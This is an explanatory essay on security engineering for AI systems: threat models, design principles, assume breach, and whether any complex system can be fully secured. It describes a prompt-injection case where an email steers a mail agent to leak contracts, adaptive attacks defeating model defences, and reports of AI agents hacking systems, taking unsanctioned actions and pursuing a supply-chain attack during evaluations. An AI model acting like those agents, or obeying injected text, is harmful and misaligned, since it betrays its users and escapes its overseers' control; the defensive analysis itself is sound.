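# Designing AI systems to fail safely in a hostile environment, and why no complex system can be fully secured

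## What it means for a system to be secure

Computer security is the branch of engineering concerned with building computer systems that keep doing what their owners want, and nothing they forbid, while someone deliberately tries to make them do otherwise. The field developed in the 1960s, when many people began to share one machine. It now extends to artificial intelligence, because companies connect AI models to mailboxes, file stores and payment systems, and an attacker who can steer a model can use anything the model can access.

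Many security engineers believe that nobody can remove every exploitable flaw from a large system. They conclude that designers should expect some defences to fail, limit the damage, arrange for failures to end in a harmless state, and keep records that show what happened. Judging this argument requires a more precise definition of "secure" than the everyday one.

### Policy, threat model and assumptions

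Engineers use "secure" in a relative sense. In *Introduction to Security*, a lecture for Princeton students, Levy defines security as a claim that a system achieves some goal despite attacks by adversaries. The claim is incomplete until someone specifies the goal, the adversaries, and the assumptions it depends on.

The security policy is the goal written out as rules for what the system must never allow and what it must keep doing. Examples are "only Alice may read this file" and "the payroll program must run on the last Friday of the month". In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) sorted violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of information, and unauthorised denial of use, giving firing a bullet into a computer as one example of the last.

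A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they can do and what needs protection. MIT's *Introduction* to its computer security course gives the example of an attacker who can guess passwords but cannot physically steal the server. A design that is secure under this threat model may offer no defence against someone who steals the server.

The remaining assumptions are about the system and its surroundings, such as that the hardware works as documented or that the tools used to build the software add no code of their own. MIT treats these as part of the threat model, but they can fail without any change in the designer's picture of the attacker. In one of the course's cases, Apple's tools for writing iPhone apps took a long time to download from China, and unofficial Chinese sites offered copies. Some of these copies inserted malicious code into the apps that developers built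 with them. The developers could not have found it by checking the code they wrote themselves.

An office file server, which stores employees' documents and supplies them over a network, shows how much depends on the threat model. The policy is that employees can open only their own files. Many such servers use the Network File System (NFS) protocol, whose simplest method of identifying people is AUTH_SYS. Red Hat's *The AUTH_SYS authentication method* explains that the user's computer sends a user number and a group number, and the server relies on them to decide what that person may open.

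Suppose first that the office has sealed its network off from outside and that its administrators control every computer on it. *NFSv4 Security Needs* (2020), a draft from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, says that AUTH_SYS may be acceptable on such a network, even without encryption, on the assumption that all attackers are kept out. Only software that the administrators installed can send requests, so a request bearing Alice's number does come from Alice's account, and the policy holds.

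In a second office, an employee plugs in their own laptop and sets it to send Alice's number, and the server returns Alice's files. Eisler (1999), in *NFS Version 2 and Version 3 Security Issues*, calls impersonation under AUTH_SYS simple. Many servers also check that requests come from a network port numbered below 1024, on the assumption that only a computer's administrator can use those ports. But the owner of a desktop machine is often its administrator, and Eisler says that in most cases the check is at best an inconvenience to the attacker. The server's code and the policy are the same in both offices, but the server is secure only in the first because the threat models differ.

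Leaving the threat model unstated has caused practical problems for NFS. Noveck (2026) admits in *Security for the NFSv4 Protocols*, a draft revision of the standard, that earlier versions contained no threat analysis and listed AUTH_SYS as merely "optional". Implementers could fairly take this to mean it was harmless, and they continued to use it heavily.

A claim that a system is secure can also become false over time. The stronger alternatives to AUTH_SYS include Kerberos, a system developed at MIT in which users prove their identity with cryptographic keys. Kerberos used 56-bit keys from the mid-1980s, when it seemed reasonable to assume that no attacker could try all 2<sup>56</sup> of them, about 72 quadrillion. According to the MIT course, trying them all now costs about $100.

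### Flaws, exploits and the parts that must work

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system break its security policy. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Network and Computer Security* (2014) lists a poor password as an example, so a vulnerability need not be a programming error. A more technical example involves the file server. On 26 March 2026 the FreeBSD project (2026), which maintains a free operating system, announced a vulnerability in every version it supported. The flaw was in the code that handles RPCSEC_GSS, the method by which NFS uses Kerberos, so an administrator who had switched from AUTH_SYS to improve security could have exposed the server by doing so.

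The attack relied on an old kind of flaw, in which a routine that validated incoming messages copied part of each message into a fixed area of memory without checking that it would fit. That part could be up to 400 bytes, far more than the space provided, and the excess overwrote neighbouring memory in a way that let an attacker run their own instructions inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The repair added one length check. FreeBSD's published entry is inconsistent about whether the attacker had to log in first, but the developer markj (2026) wrote in *rpcsec_gss*, the note accompanying the repair, that an unauthenticated user could carry out the attack.

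An exploit is a working method, usually a program, for using a vulnerability. The missing length check was a vulnerability from the day someone wrote the routine, but an attacker still had to work out exactly which bytes to send. That step used to require expertise that few people had. Anthropic, an AI company, reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview wrote, on its own, an exploit for FreeBSD's NFS server that lets an attacker run code on the machine remotely.

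The trusted computing base of a system consists of the parts that must work correctly for its security policy to hold. On the FreeBSD server it includes the kernel, which contains the faulty copying routine. It doesn't include a spelling checker running under Bob's account, because whatever goes wrong in the checker, the server still refuses to give Bob Alice's files. Under AUTH_SYS the trusted computing base includes every computer on the network, since any of them can send a false user number, which is why the first office had to control them all. Kerberos removes most of that dependence, but it adds code that must also be correct, and the FreeBSD flaw was in such code.

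The FreeBSD announcement credits the discovery to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, "using Claude". Claude is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce a fitting continuation of whatever text it receives. If it receives a page of source code and a question about the code's weak points, it continues with an answer. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions. An agent asked to deal with an invoice might open the mailbox, save the attachment to the file server and reply to the supplier.

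In a prompt injection attack, an attacker makes a model act for them by placing text in material it reads. Suppose Alice has an agent that sorts her mail and has the same access to the file server as she does. A stranger sends her a message telling the agent to attach her contracts to the reply. If the model follows the instruction, the stranger gets the contracts without needing a password or a bug in the server's code. The server has checked the request correctly, because the agent had permission to read those files. By giving the agent her own access, Alice has made the model part of the trusted computing base for her files.

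### From patching to design principles

MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace the origins of computer security to time-sharing, in which several people at separate terminals used one computer at once. The United States military wanted to keep secret files on such machines while people without clearance for those files used the same system. To find out whether a machine could do this safely, its owners had "tiger teams" try to break into it, then repaired the flaws the teams found.

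*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report by a panel working for the Air Force, found that no known tiger team had failed to break into the system it attacked. The designers of existing systems had guarded against accidents but had never seriously considered a malicious user. Fixing the flaws a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all. Even if a team found none, the system's security would still be unknown, because the outcome depended so much on who was on the team. Researchers later named this practice of finding and fixing flaws "penetrate and patch", and *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994) describes it as unending in most cases.

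Anderson's panel was writing about systems that nobody had designed to withstand attack, so its findings left open whether a better design would do better. Multics, a time-sharing system with security among its original goals, offered a test. Paul Karger and Roger Schell attacked it for the Air Force, published the results in 1974, and reprinted them with a commentary in *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002). They thought Multics was significantly better than its contemporaries but still found serious vulnerabilities. They also planted a trap door, a hidden entry point, in the development copy of Multics at MIT and confirmed that the manufacturer, Honeywell, had shipped the trap door to a computer at the Pentagon. Their published report hinted at the trap door, but nobody found it for about another year, until it caused an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. They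 concluded that a team of testers can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that none remain.

Saltzer and Schroeder, both at MIT, gave the underlying reason in 1975 when they described security as a "negative" requirement. MIT's course illustrates this with a file of student grades that only the teaching assistants may read. One working path through the code is enough to let the assistants in, but keeping everyone else out means ruling out every other path, including a bug in the server, a guessed password, a stolen laptop and an attacker who takes a job in the registrar's office. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that researchers were working on techniques for systematically excluding flaws, but that nobody yet had a complete method that worked for building large general-purpose systems. Their "yet" leaves room for progress, so the claim that full security is impossible needs a separate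 argument.

In the absence of such a method, they offered eight design principles, drawn from experience, which they expected to reduce both the number of flaws and their seriousness:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.
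- Open design: rely on keys and passwords that owners can protect, never on attackers' ignorance of how the system works.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys in different hands, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes.
- Least privilege: give each program and each user only the powers the job needs.
- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on, since information can leak between them through it.
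- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough to use that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

They described these more as warnings than as absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves a careful second look. Smith (2012), reviewing the list nearly four decades later, judged that five of the eight still thrived, while simplicity, complete mediation and psychological acceptability had lost their central place. Simplicity may be the most serious loss, since inspection depends on it. Smith attributed its decline to the market, because companies survive by selling improvements and each improvement makes the product more complicated.

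The principle most relevant to safe failure is fail-safe defaults, and the argument for it depends on which mistakes people notice. When a system grants access only by explicit permission, a faulty rule tends to lock out someone who should have access, and that person soon complains. If the system instead lists the people to keep out, a faulty rule tends to let one of them in, which may never come to light in ordinary use. This argument assumes that refusing access is safe, but the same paper lists denial of use as a violation, so refusal is safe only where people can tolerate being locked out. Smith gives the example of a shop's back door, which stays locked against thieves but has a "panic lock" that opens in an emergency.

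Complete mediation and least privilege apply to boundaries within a system. Eisler describes NFS servers that check a computer's right to a set of files only once, when it first connects, and then give it an identifier called a file handle. An attacker who steals or guesses a handle, and can impersonate a user, can reach the files without passing the check. Least privilege limits what an attacker gains after getting past a boundary. Alice's agent, for example, could have sorted her mail without access to her contracts.

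Traceability comes from compromise recording, one of two principles that Saltzer and Schroeder mentioned in addition to their eight. They borrowed both from physical security and thought they applied to computers "only imperfectly". The other, work factor, compares the resources an attack requires with those the attacker has. Compromise recording means that a system that cannot prevent a loss may at least keep reliable evidence of it, as a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock will show damage after a theft. But breaking into a computer usually leaves no physical damage, they noted, and a clever attacker can undo the records stored inside it. Karger and Schell had already done so on Multics, where they erased the evidence of their changes from the dates that the system kept for each file. Logging has since become standard, and Smith calls it an essential feature of every secure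 system, but the objection from 1975 still applies to any log that an attacker can alter after taking over the machine.

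## Assuming a hostile environment

Assuming a hostile environment means supposing that everything an attacker can influence, such as a message, a file or the timing of a request, will take whichever value does the most harm. Engineers taking ordinary precautions assume only that things go wrong now and then, at a rate they can measure and plan for. For example, a failing disk can destroy part of a log but is very unlikely to destroy exactly the lines that record a theft, whereas an attacker who has taken over the machine will look for those lines first.

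### Accident and attack

Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995) is the best-known statement of this difference. (Ross Anderson is not the Anderson of the 1972 Air Force report.) They studied cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges by which computers on a network establish who they are dealing with. Such a protocol may have only two to five messages, yet researchers routinely found bugs in well-known ones years after publication. Anderson and Needham attributed the difficulty to an opponent who can alter messages at will. They compared the designer's task to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong" at the worst possible moment. They called this Satan's computer and contrasted it with Murphy's, which goes wrong by chance. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, adds that the opponent keeps trying, so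 a design has to survive the worst moment again and again.

An attacker can quickly find a fault that ordinary use rarely triggers. Suppose one request in a million triggers a fault that makes a file server return any file. An office that sends 1,000 requests a day will trigger it about once in 1,000 days, or a little under three years. A tester who sends 100,000 random requests has a 90% chance of never seeing it. An attacker whose script sends 1,000 random requests a second will find it in about 17 minutes on average, and has a 97% chance of finding it within an hour. The attacker can then repeat the request that worked, and the server will fail every time. If the source code is public, the attacker may be able to find the fault by reading the code instead of guessing.

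In symbols, let *p(x)* be the probability that ordinary use produces the input *x*, and *L(x)* the harm that follows from it. An engineer guarding against accidents tries to keep the average harm low:

Σ *p(x)* · *L(x)*, summed over all inputs.

Against an attacker who can send any input in a set *A*, the relevant quantity is the worst case:

max *L(x)*, over all *x* in *A*.

An attacker chooses the input *x*, so its probability *p(x)* in ordinary traffic no longer matters, and a failure rate measured on that traffic does not predict how often the system will fail under attack. The rarity of a harmful input protects the system only if an attacker has no practical way to find it. Trying every 128-bit key at a billion keys a second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years, so designers can rely on keys of that length, but no longer on the 56-bit keys of early Kerberos.

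An attacker may look for more than bugs. In *Foundations of Computer Security*, a University of Texas lecture, Young points out that designers must also find features that people can misuse when the program works as intended. The ability to attach files was such a feature in Alice's agent.

### Four standard forms of the assumption

Engineers use a few standard versions of the assumption that an attacker is present, because the general assumption is too vague to design with. Each version rules out something a designer might otherwise rely on.

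Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, is to assume that the attacker knows the design and lacks only the key. Saltzer and Schroeder's "open design" is the same idea. An owner can replace a stolen key in minutes, but can hardly replace a design every time an employee leaves or someone reverse-engineers the program. The principle now applies well beyond ciphers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) treat it as the standard for judging defences of language models, and add that evaluators should also assume the attacker has plenty of computing power.

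In 1983, the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao proposed a model in which the attacker controls the network. The attacker can read, block, delay, alter, repeat or invent any message, but cannot break the cryptography without the key. Suppose Alice's computer sends her bank an encrypted and signed order to pay a supplier £500. The attacker cannot read or change the order, but can record it and send it again the next day, so that the bank pays twice. To prevent this, the bank can first send Alice's computer a new random number, require the order to include it, and accept each number only once. A designer thinking only of accidents would have no reason to add that step, because noise on the line would almost never produce a perfect copy of yesterday's order.

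Under zero trust, an organisation treats its own premises with suspicion too. *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020), from the US standards agency NIST, describes systems in which nobody gains access merely by being on the right network or using a company machine. A gatekeeper in front of each resource checks the user, the device and the access rules before granting access for a single session. The office with the sealed network and the AUTH_SYS file server would fail this standard because its server accepts any user number sent from inside the network.

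Designers who "assume breach" go further and suppose that an attacker already controls some component. Schneier recommended much the same in 2001, when he told engineers to imagine an adversary inside the system. For each component, the designer lists what an attacker controlling it could read, change and send, and who would notice. Doing this for Alice's mail agent would have put her contracts on the list before any stranger emailed it.

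In *Assume Breach When Building AI Apps*, Bargury (2024) advises developers to treat jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its built-in restrictions, as trivial to find. Bargury also advises them to withhold any power the application doesn't need and to make the application easy to monitor. Bargury compares the situation to hiring a talented expert who defrauded their last employer. As evidence, Bargury cites a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference that collected more than 17,000 jailbreaking conversations without noticeably slowing the discovery of new jailbreaks. Bargury is an executive at a company that sells security monitoring, so the advice suits the business, but the principle of assuming breach is much older than the company.

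All four forms limit the attacker in some way. Kerckhoffs's attacker lacks the key, Dolev and Yao's cannot break the cryptography, and the attacker under "assume breach" has not compromised every component. No design could withstand an attacker without limits, so even designers who claim to assume the worst always assume some limit.

### What outsiders control around an AI agent

A file server receives requests in a fixed format. An agent reads almost anything, and outsiders write much of what it reads or depends on:

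- Web pages: anyone can publish one, and comment sections let strangers write on other people's.
- Email: anyone who knows the address can send text and attachments.
- Tool output: an honest search tool or database passes on whatever a stranger typed into it, such as a supplier's name on a form.
- Other agents: they may work for someone else, or may themselves have read hostile text.
- Training data: developers gather much of it from the public web, where an attacker can plant material for a future model to learn from. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in October 2025 that this may be easier than researchers had believed.
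- Software packages: agents and their developers install code written by strangers, as the Chinese app developers did when they downloaded altered copies of Apple's tools.

How far a model can learn to ignore hostile text is a separate problem. An agent can't refuse to read all text from outsiders, because it has to read an invoice, for example, before it can pay it.

Harm can also start with the model. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (ABC News, 2026) describes an AI system, trained to probe for vulnerabilities, that acted on its own to hack another company. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the same summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Agents under test at the AI Security Institute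 also took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which is an attack through software that the victim installs.

A designer can plan for much of this without settling questions about the model's intent. A hijacked model and a model that pursues its task by forbidden means both use valid credentials to do what the policy forbids, so the same limits on their powers apply. However, an outsider has to work through whatever text they can get in front of the model, while the model already has access to everything its operators have given it, which may include details of how they monitor it.

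### Testing against attackers who adapt

A defender has to commit to a defence before the attacker chooses an attack. Suppose a developer builds a filter that recognises 500 known malicious prompts, then tests it on those 500. The filter scores perfectly, but an attacker may get past it by rewording one of the prompts. The developer needed to know how the filter handles the best attack that someone who has studied it can find, but the test only measured how well it handles attacks that people wrote before it existed.

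Many developers had tested their language model defences against fixed collections of old attacks, or with generic attack programs not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 recent defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

An adaptive test has no natural end, because the testers could always try for another week. Nasr and colleagues distinguish a defence that would take more computation to break than current technology can deliver from one that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours. They would not count the second as secure in the cryptographer's sense. When a defence does not meet that standard, a test result means little unless the testers also report what resources they used and what they knew about the defence, because a failed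 attack may reflect only the testers' own limits, as with the tiger teams.

### How strong an attacker to assume

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gave designers reason to stop assuming that breaking into a well-defended network takes a skilled team and a lot of time. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model must break into without human help. It represents the office network of a fictional firm doing sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the builders had left a weak route for models to find. This one was meant to test whether a model could discover a route that nobody had planted, according to the institute's technical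 report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts at the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber test. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took five hours and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. In April the strongest result had come from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a small, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts in the institute's tests.

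The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automated controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice. The network was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but less to search. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended, though no passwords. The result is therefore weak evidence about getting in from outside, but much better evidence about what happens under assume breach, where the attacker starts with a foothold. Such an attacker can take over a carefully built network for the price of a cheap flight if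 nobody interrupts.

It is realistic to assume that some attackers will use AI without safeguards, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's filters. In the AI Security Institute's tests, two recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026, an open equivalent would appear between March and June 2027. The Institute cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

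Real attacks look less exotic. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September, often with cheap open models. The agency also said that none of the weaknesses these attackers used were new. Most organisations are still more likely to lose data through an old flaw they never fixed than through a new one found by AI. But a threat model has to last as long as the system it covers, and many systems companies build now will still be running when the ability to find new flaws with AI is common.

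### What paranoia costs, and where to stop

Every extra security check costs money and gets in somebody's way. Young notes that people build systems to do something useful, and that users may treat security as a nuisance to bypass or disable. If Alice's agent asks her to approve each of 100 messages a day, she may soon approve them without reading them, which would make the check useless. Young also quotes an old military adage, "He who defends everything defends nothing." Spreading money over every imaginable threat leaves less for the likely ones.

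*The worst truism in information security* offers a way to decide how much is enough. The truism in question is that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders must be perfect, which Young's lecture also teaches. The essay's reply is that defenders win when a break-in costs more than it is worth. As a rough formula, an attack pays when

*q* · *V* > *C* + *D*,

where *q* is the chance of success, *V* is what the asset is worth to the attacker, *C* is the cost of trying and *D* is the expected cost of getting caught. Storing passwords only in scrambled form lowers *V*, because a thief gets less that they can use. Monitoring raises *D*, and can reverse the truism, since an intruder in a watched network must avoid every mistake.

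Cheap AI attackers can make more targets worth attacking. Suppose that breaking into a firm once took an expert three weeks at $1,000 a working day, or $15,000. By this reasoning, customer records worth $10,000 to a thief were safe. If *C* falls to a few hundred dollars, they are safe only if *D* is large or *q* is small. The test did not measure *D* because nobody was watching Zero Energy, and a defender who can afford one improvement might do well to start by raising *D*. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief* argues for spending more, blaming "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses.

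The formula is limited because it counts only the attacker's gains and losses. A gang demanding $50,000 from a hospital may cause far more harm than that to its patients, and a foreign intelligence service may not care about profit at all. The essay warns that wrong estimates can lead a designer to a rigorous-looking conclusion that the system is safe, and that anyone who plans for amateurs will fare badly against Russian military intelligence. It recommends erring on the side of a stronger adversary.

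Anyone with an email address can reach the agent at Alice's office, so its designer might plan for a patient stranger who knows which software the office uses, can send as many messages as they like, and has a few hundred dollars to spend on a model. The designer might leave out a government that has tampered with the model's training data, because a small office could neither detect nor prevent that. A defence contractor using the same software would have to plan for that government, and might decide to keep the agent away from its secret files. Both should write down which attackers they have excluded and why, which the early NFS standards did not do.

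## The argument that no complex system can be fully secured

Even when designers plan for the right attackers, many engineers expect every defence to fail eventually. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has stated this view most bluntly. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) states that "Every security system will eventually fail", that no system is 100% secure, and that anyone whose system has not yet failed should "just wait longer". It calls this the Fundamental Theorem of Security. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) calls it the Fundamental Thesis of Security, which is more accurate because a theorem needs a proof and neither paper gives one.

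The evidence in the 2016 paper is a list of historical failures. People have forged signatures, picked locks, escaped from maximum-security prisons, emptied bank vaults and broken cryptographic protocols. These examples show that each kind of safeguard has sometimes failed, but the thesis is about every individual safeguard. Most locks are probably never picked. If burglars pick 1% of locks each year, a town with 1,000 locks will have about ten failures to report this year, even though about 990 locks held.

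Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, reached a milder conclusion after testing more than 100 AI products. The last of the eight lessons in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is that "The work of securing AI systems will never be complete". The team argues that people make mistakes and that an attacker with enough resources can get past any defence. It was responding to the AI company Safe Superintelligence, which had described safety as a technical problem that engineering and scientific breakthroughs would solve.

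The Microsoft researchers expect engineers to largely control prompt injection without eliminating it, as they say has happened with buffer overflows, the kind of memory error behind the FreeBSD flaw. They don't predict that attackers will break every system. They may be too optimistic about buffer overflows. *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* (Böhme, 2025) reports that the wider family of errors that includes them still accounts for 72% of the exploits seen in real attacks. Because this figure is a share, it doesn't show whether such attacks have become rarer, but it does show that attackers still rely on these errors.

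### The argument step by step

Neither Yampolskiy nor the Microsoft team sets out the argument in full. It seems to need five premises:

1. Every complex system contains flaws.
2. No method finds or rules out all of them.
3. An attacker needs only a few.
4. Attackers keep trying.
5. Systems, the people who use them and their surroundings keep changing, which creates new openings.

The claim that every complex system contains flaws is based on the track record of past systems. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the premises behind what guests said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that Yampolskiy's case rested partly on the unstated premise that nobody has ever built a complex software system and kept it free of bugs indefinitely. The record is poor even for software with large security budgets. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees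 in Security*, notes that at a 2024 hacking contest, Manfred Paul alone demonstrated working exploits for Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Edge.

However, nobody could recognise an exception just by using it, because a flawless program behaves exactly like one whose flaws have stayed hidden. The premise also applies only to complex systems. Yampolskiy grants that people can check the source code of a program that plays noughts and crosses and control it completely, but nobody has specified how complex a system must be for the premise to apply.

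Böhme gives two main reasons why no method finds every flaw. One is that designers don't know in advance everything a system must never do. In 2018 Google released Markup, a phone tool that let people crop pictures. Five years later, researchers found that it marked the unwanted part as cropped but left the data in the file. Someone who cropped a card number out of a photo could still have sent the number with it. A test for this would have been easy to write if someone had thought of the problem.

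The other reason is that engineers reason about a simplified model of a system, while attackers deal with the real one. In 2023 a researcher disclosed a flaw in some AMD processors that leaked data between programs that were supposed to be isolated, so even a program with no errors of its own could lose secrets. Testing the real system avoids this problem, but testers can try only some of the possible inputs. Suricata, a program that watches networks for intruders, went through years of automated testing before someone reading the code found a one-line error that could crash it. Results in logic also show that no general procedure can settle such questions for every possible program, though they don't rule out settling them for a particular one.

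The number of flaws an attacker needs depends on the system's design. One missing length check was enough on the FreeBSD server. Böhme describes how iPhones became harder to "jailbreak", which means removing the manufacturer's restrictions. Hackers compete to jailbreak each new model, and for several years they succeeded within weeks of each release. By 2022, two researchers who could already read and write the kernel's memory, which had once been enough, needed another eight months to finish. When an attack depends on a chain of flaws, repairing one of them can stop the whole attack.

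Whether attackers keep trying depends on what they stand to gain. Böhme argues that a system nobody wants to attack may look secure only because nobody has tested it. That is a good reason to distrust a record without breaches, but it also means that a badly flawed system may never be attacked. The premise that attackers will keep trying is plausible for a web browser but doubtful for a hobbyist's weather station.

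The last premise, about change, is the easiest to support. Kerberos keys became too short because computers got faster. Microsoft's red team found an AI video-processing service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could reach the service's internal resources by uploading a specially made file. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a fix may introduce a new risk.

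### Three conclusions from the same premises

People use these premises to support three conclusions: that nobody can prove a system secure against every attack, that attackers will eventually break every system, and that no system can be secure enough for its purpose.

The conclusion about proof is the best supported of the three and needs only the premise that no method rules out every flaw. Herley and van Oorschot (2017) explain in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that deduction gives certainty only about what follows from a set of assumptions. People have to observe a real machine to find out whether it satisfies those assumptions, and observation can mislead them. The conclusion would therefore hold even for a system that had no flaws and that nobody ever attacked.

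The prediction that attackers will break every system needs all five premises. A system can lack a proof of security and still have no flaws. For the prediction to come true, a usable flaw has to remain, someone has to look for it, and the supply of flaws must not run out before they succeed. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) distinguishes what can happen from what will happen. Attacks on well-defended systems can take months of skilled work, so some possible attacks never take place. Some textbooks still treat "can" and "will" as the same in computer security, on the grounds that many attacks require almost no resources to try.

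The conclusion that no system can be secure enough does not follow from the other two, because none of the five premises is about what a system is for or how much risk its owner can accept. Suppose an office keeps a file server for five years, with a 1% chance of a break-in each year. Nobody can prove the server secure, and if the office kept it for ever, somebody would almost certainly break in. But the chance of a break-in over the five years is only 4.9%. If a break-in would cost the office £20,000, the expected loss is about £980, a loss the office might well accept for five years of shared files.

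To show that the server is inadequate, someone would also have to examine the office, its attackers and its files, and show that the risk exceeds what the office can tolerate. That step is unnecessary if the purpose allows no risk at all, as Yampolskiy says of controlling a superintelligent AI. If a system is acceptable only with a proof that it will never fail, the lack of such a proof is enough to rule it out.

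### How long "eventually" might be

The prediction of eventual failure also depends on how the risk changes over time. Let *h*<sub>t</sub> be the chance that attackers break a system in year *t*, given that it has survived until then. Engineers call this the hazard. The chance that the system survives *T* years is

(1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *h*<sub>T</sub>).

With a constant hazard of 1% a year, a system's chance of surviving a century is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, so the risk of a break-in is about 63%. That risk passes 99% after 459 years and keeps approaching 100%, so a break-in is almost certain eventually.

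Now suppose the hazard starts at 1% and halves every year because the owners repair flaws faster than new ones appear. The yearly chances of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on add up to 2%, and the exact chance that attackers ever break the system is slightly lower, at 1.99%. The system therefore has about a 98% chance of never being broken, even though the hazard never reaches zero and nobody could prove the system secure.

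In general, failure is certain in the long run only if the yearly hazards add up to infinity, which can happen very slowly. If the hazard is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and failure is certain, but the system would take roughly 10<sup>30</sup> years to reach a 50% chance of having failed.

| Yearly hazard | Broken within 10 years | Broken within 100 years | Ever broken |
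|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 2.9% | 5.1% | 100% |
| Starts at 1% and halves every year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The thesis therefore depends on the hazard not shrinking too fast, and even then it may have no implications for any period that matters to the owner.

There is some evidence of a constant hazard, though only over short periods. Erland Jonsson and a colleague at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden asked students to break into a computer system and recorded how long it took. According to the *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a 1996 meeting on computer assurance, the times appeared to follow an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. A constant hazard produces this pattern, in this case a 22% chance of a break-in during each hour, no matter how long the system has already held out. But an experiment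 measured in hours can't show what happens over years as owners fix the flaws attackers find. The iPhone's history suggests that a determined company can lower the hazard for a while.

It is much harder to keep lowering the hazard. Each new feature, supplier or employee can raise it again, and so can a sudden improvement in attackers' tools, such as the one the AI Security Institute measured in 2026. The prediction of eventual failure therefore depends most on the premise that systems and their surroundings change, since an unchanging system in an unchanging world might gradually run out of flaws that anyone could find. The hazard for a connected system in heavy use is probably closer to constant than to halving every year. This is a judgement about such systems and doesn't follow from the fact that nobody can prove them secure.

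### Claims that no observation can refute

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, found that much of the advice security experts give cannot be refuted. This follows from the limit that Karger and Schell found in testing, which is that a break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure. For example, to refute the claim "your account is insecure unless your password has at least eight characters", someone would have to show that an account with a shorter password was secure, which is impossible. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but a defender of the rule could always reply that Herley had been lucky so far.

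A claim that a security measure is sufficient can be refuted. If someone says that a random 40-character password is enough to stop guessing, one successful guess proves them wrong. New evidence can therefore show that people need more protection, but never that a measure was unnecessary, so measures pile up. Herley cites a calculation that someone who follows the advice to use a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

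The same reasoning weakens the prediction that every system will fail. Herley shows that no observation can refute a claim that something will happen unless the claim includes a time limit. "Just wait longer" explicitly removes the time limit, so even a system that had survived 500 years of attacks wouldn't count against the thesis. New break-ins don't show that every system will fail, because people would also expect them if most systems were vulnerable and a few were not.

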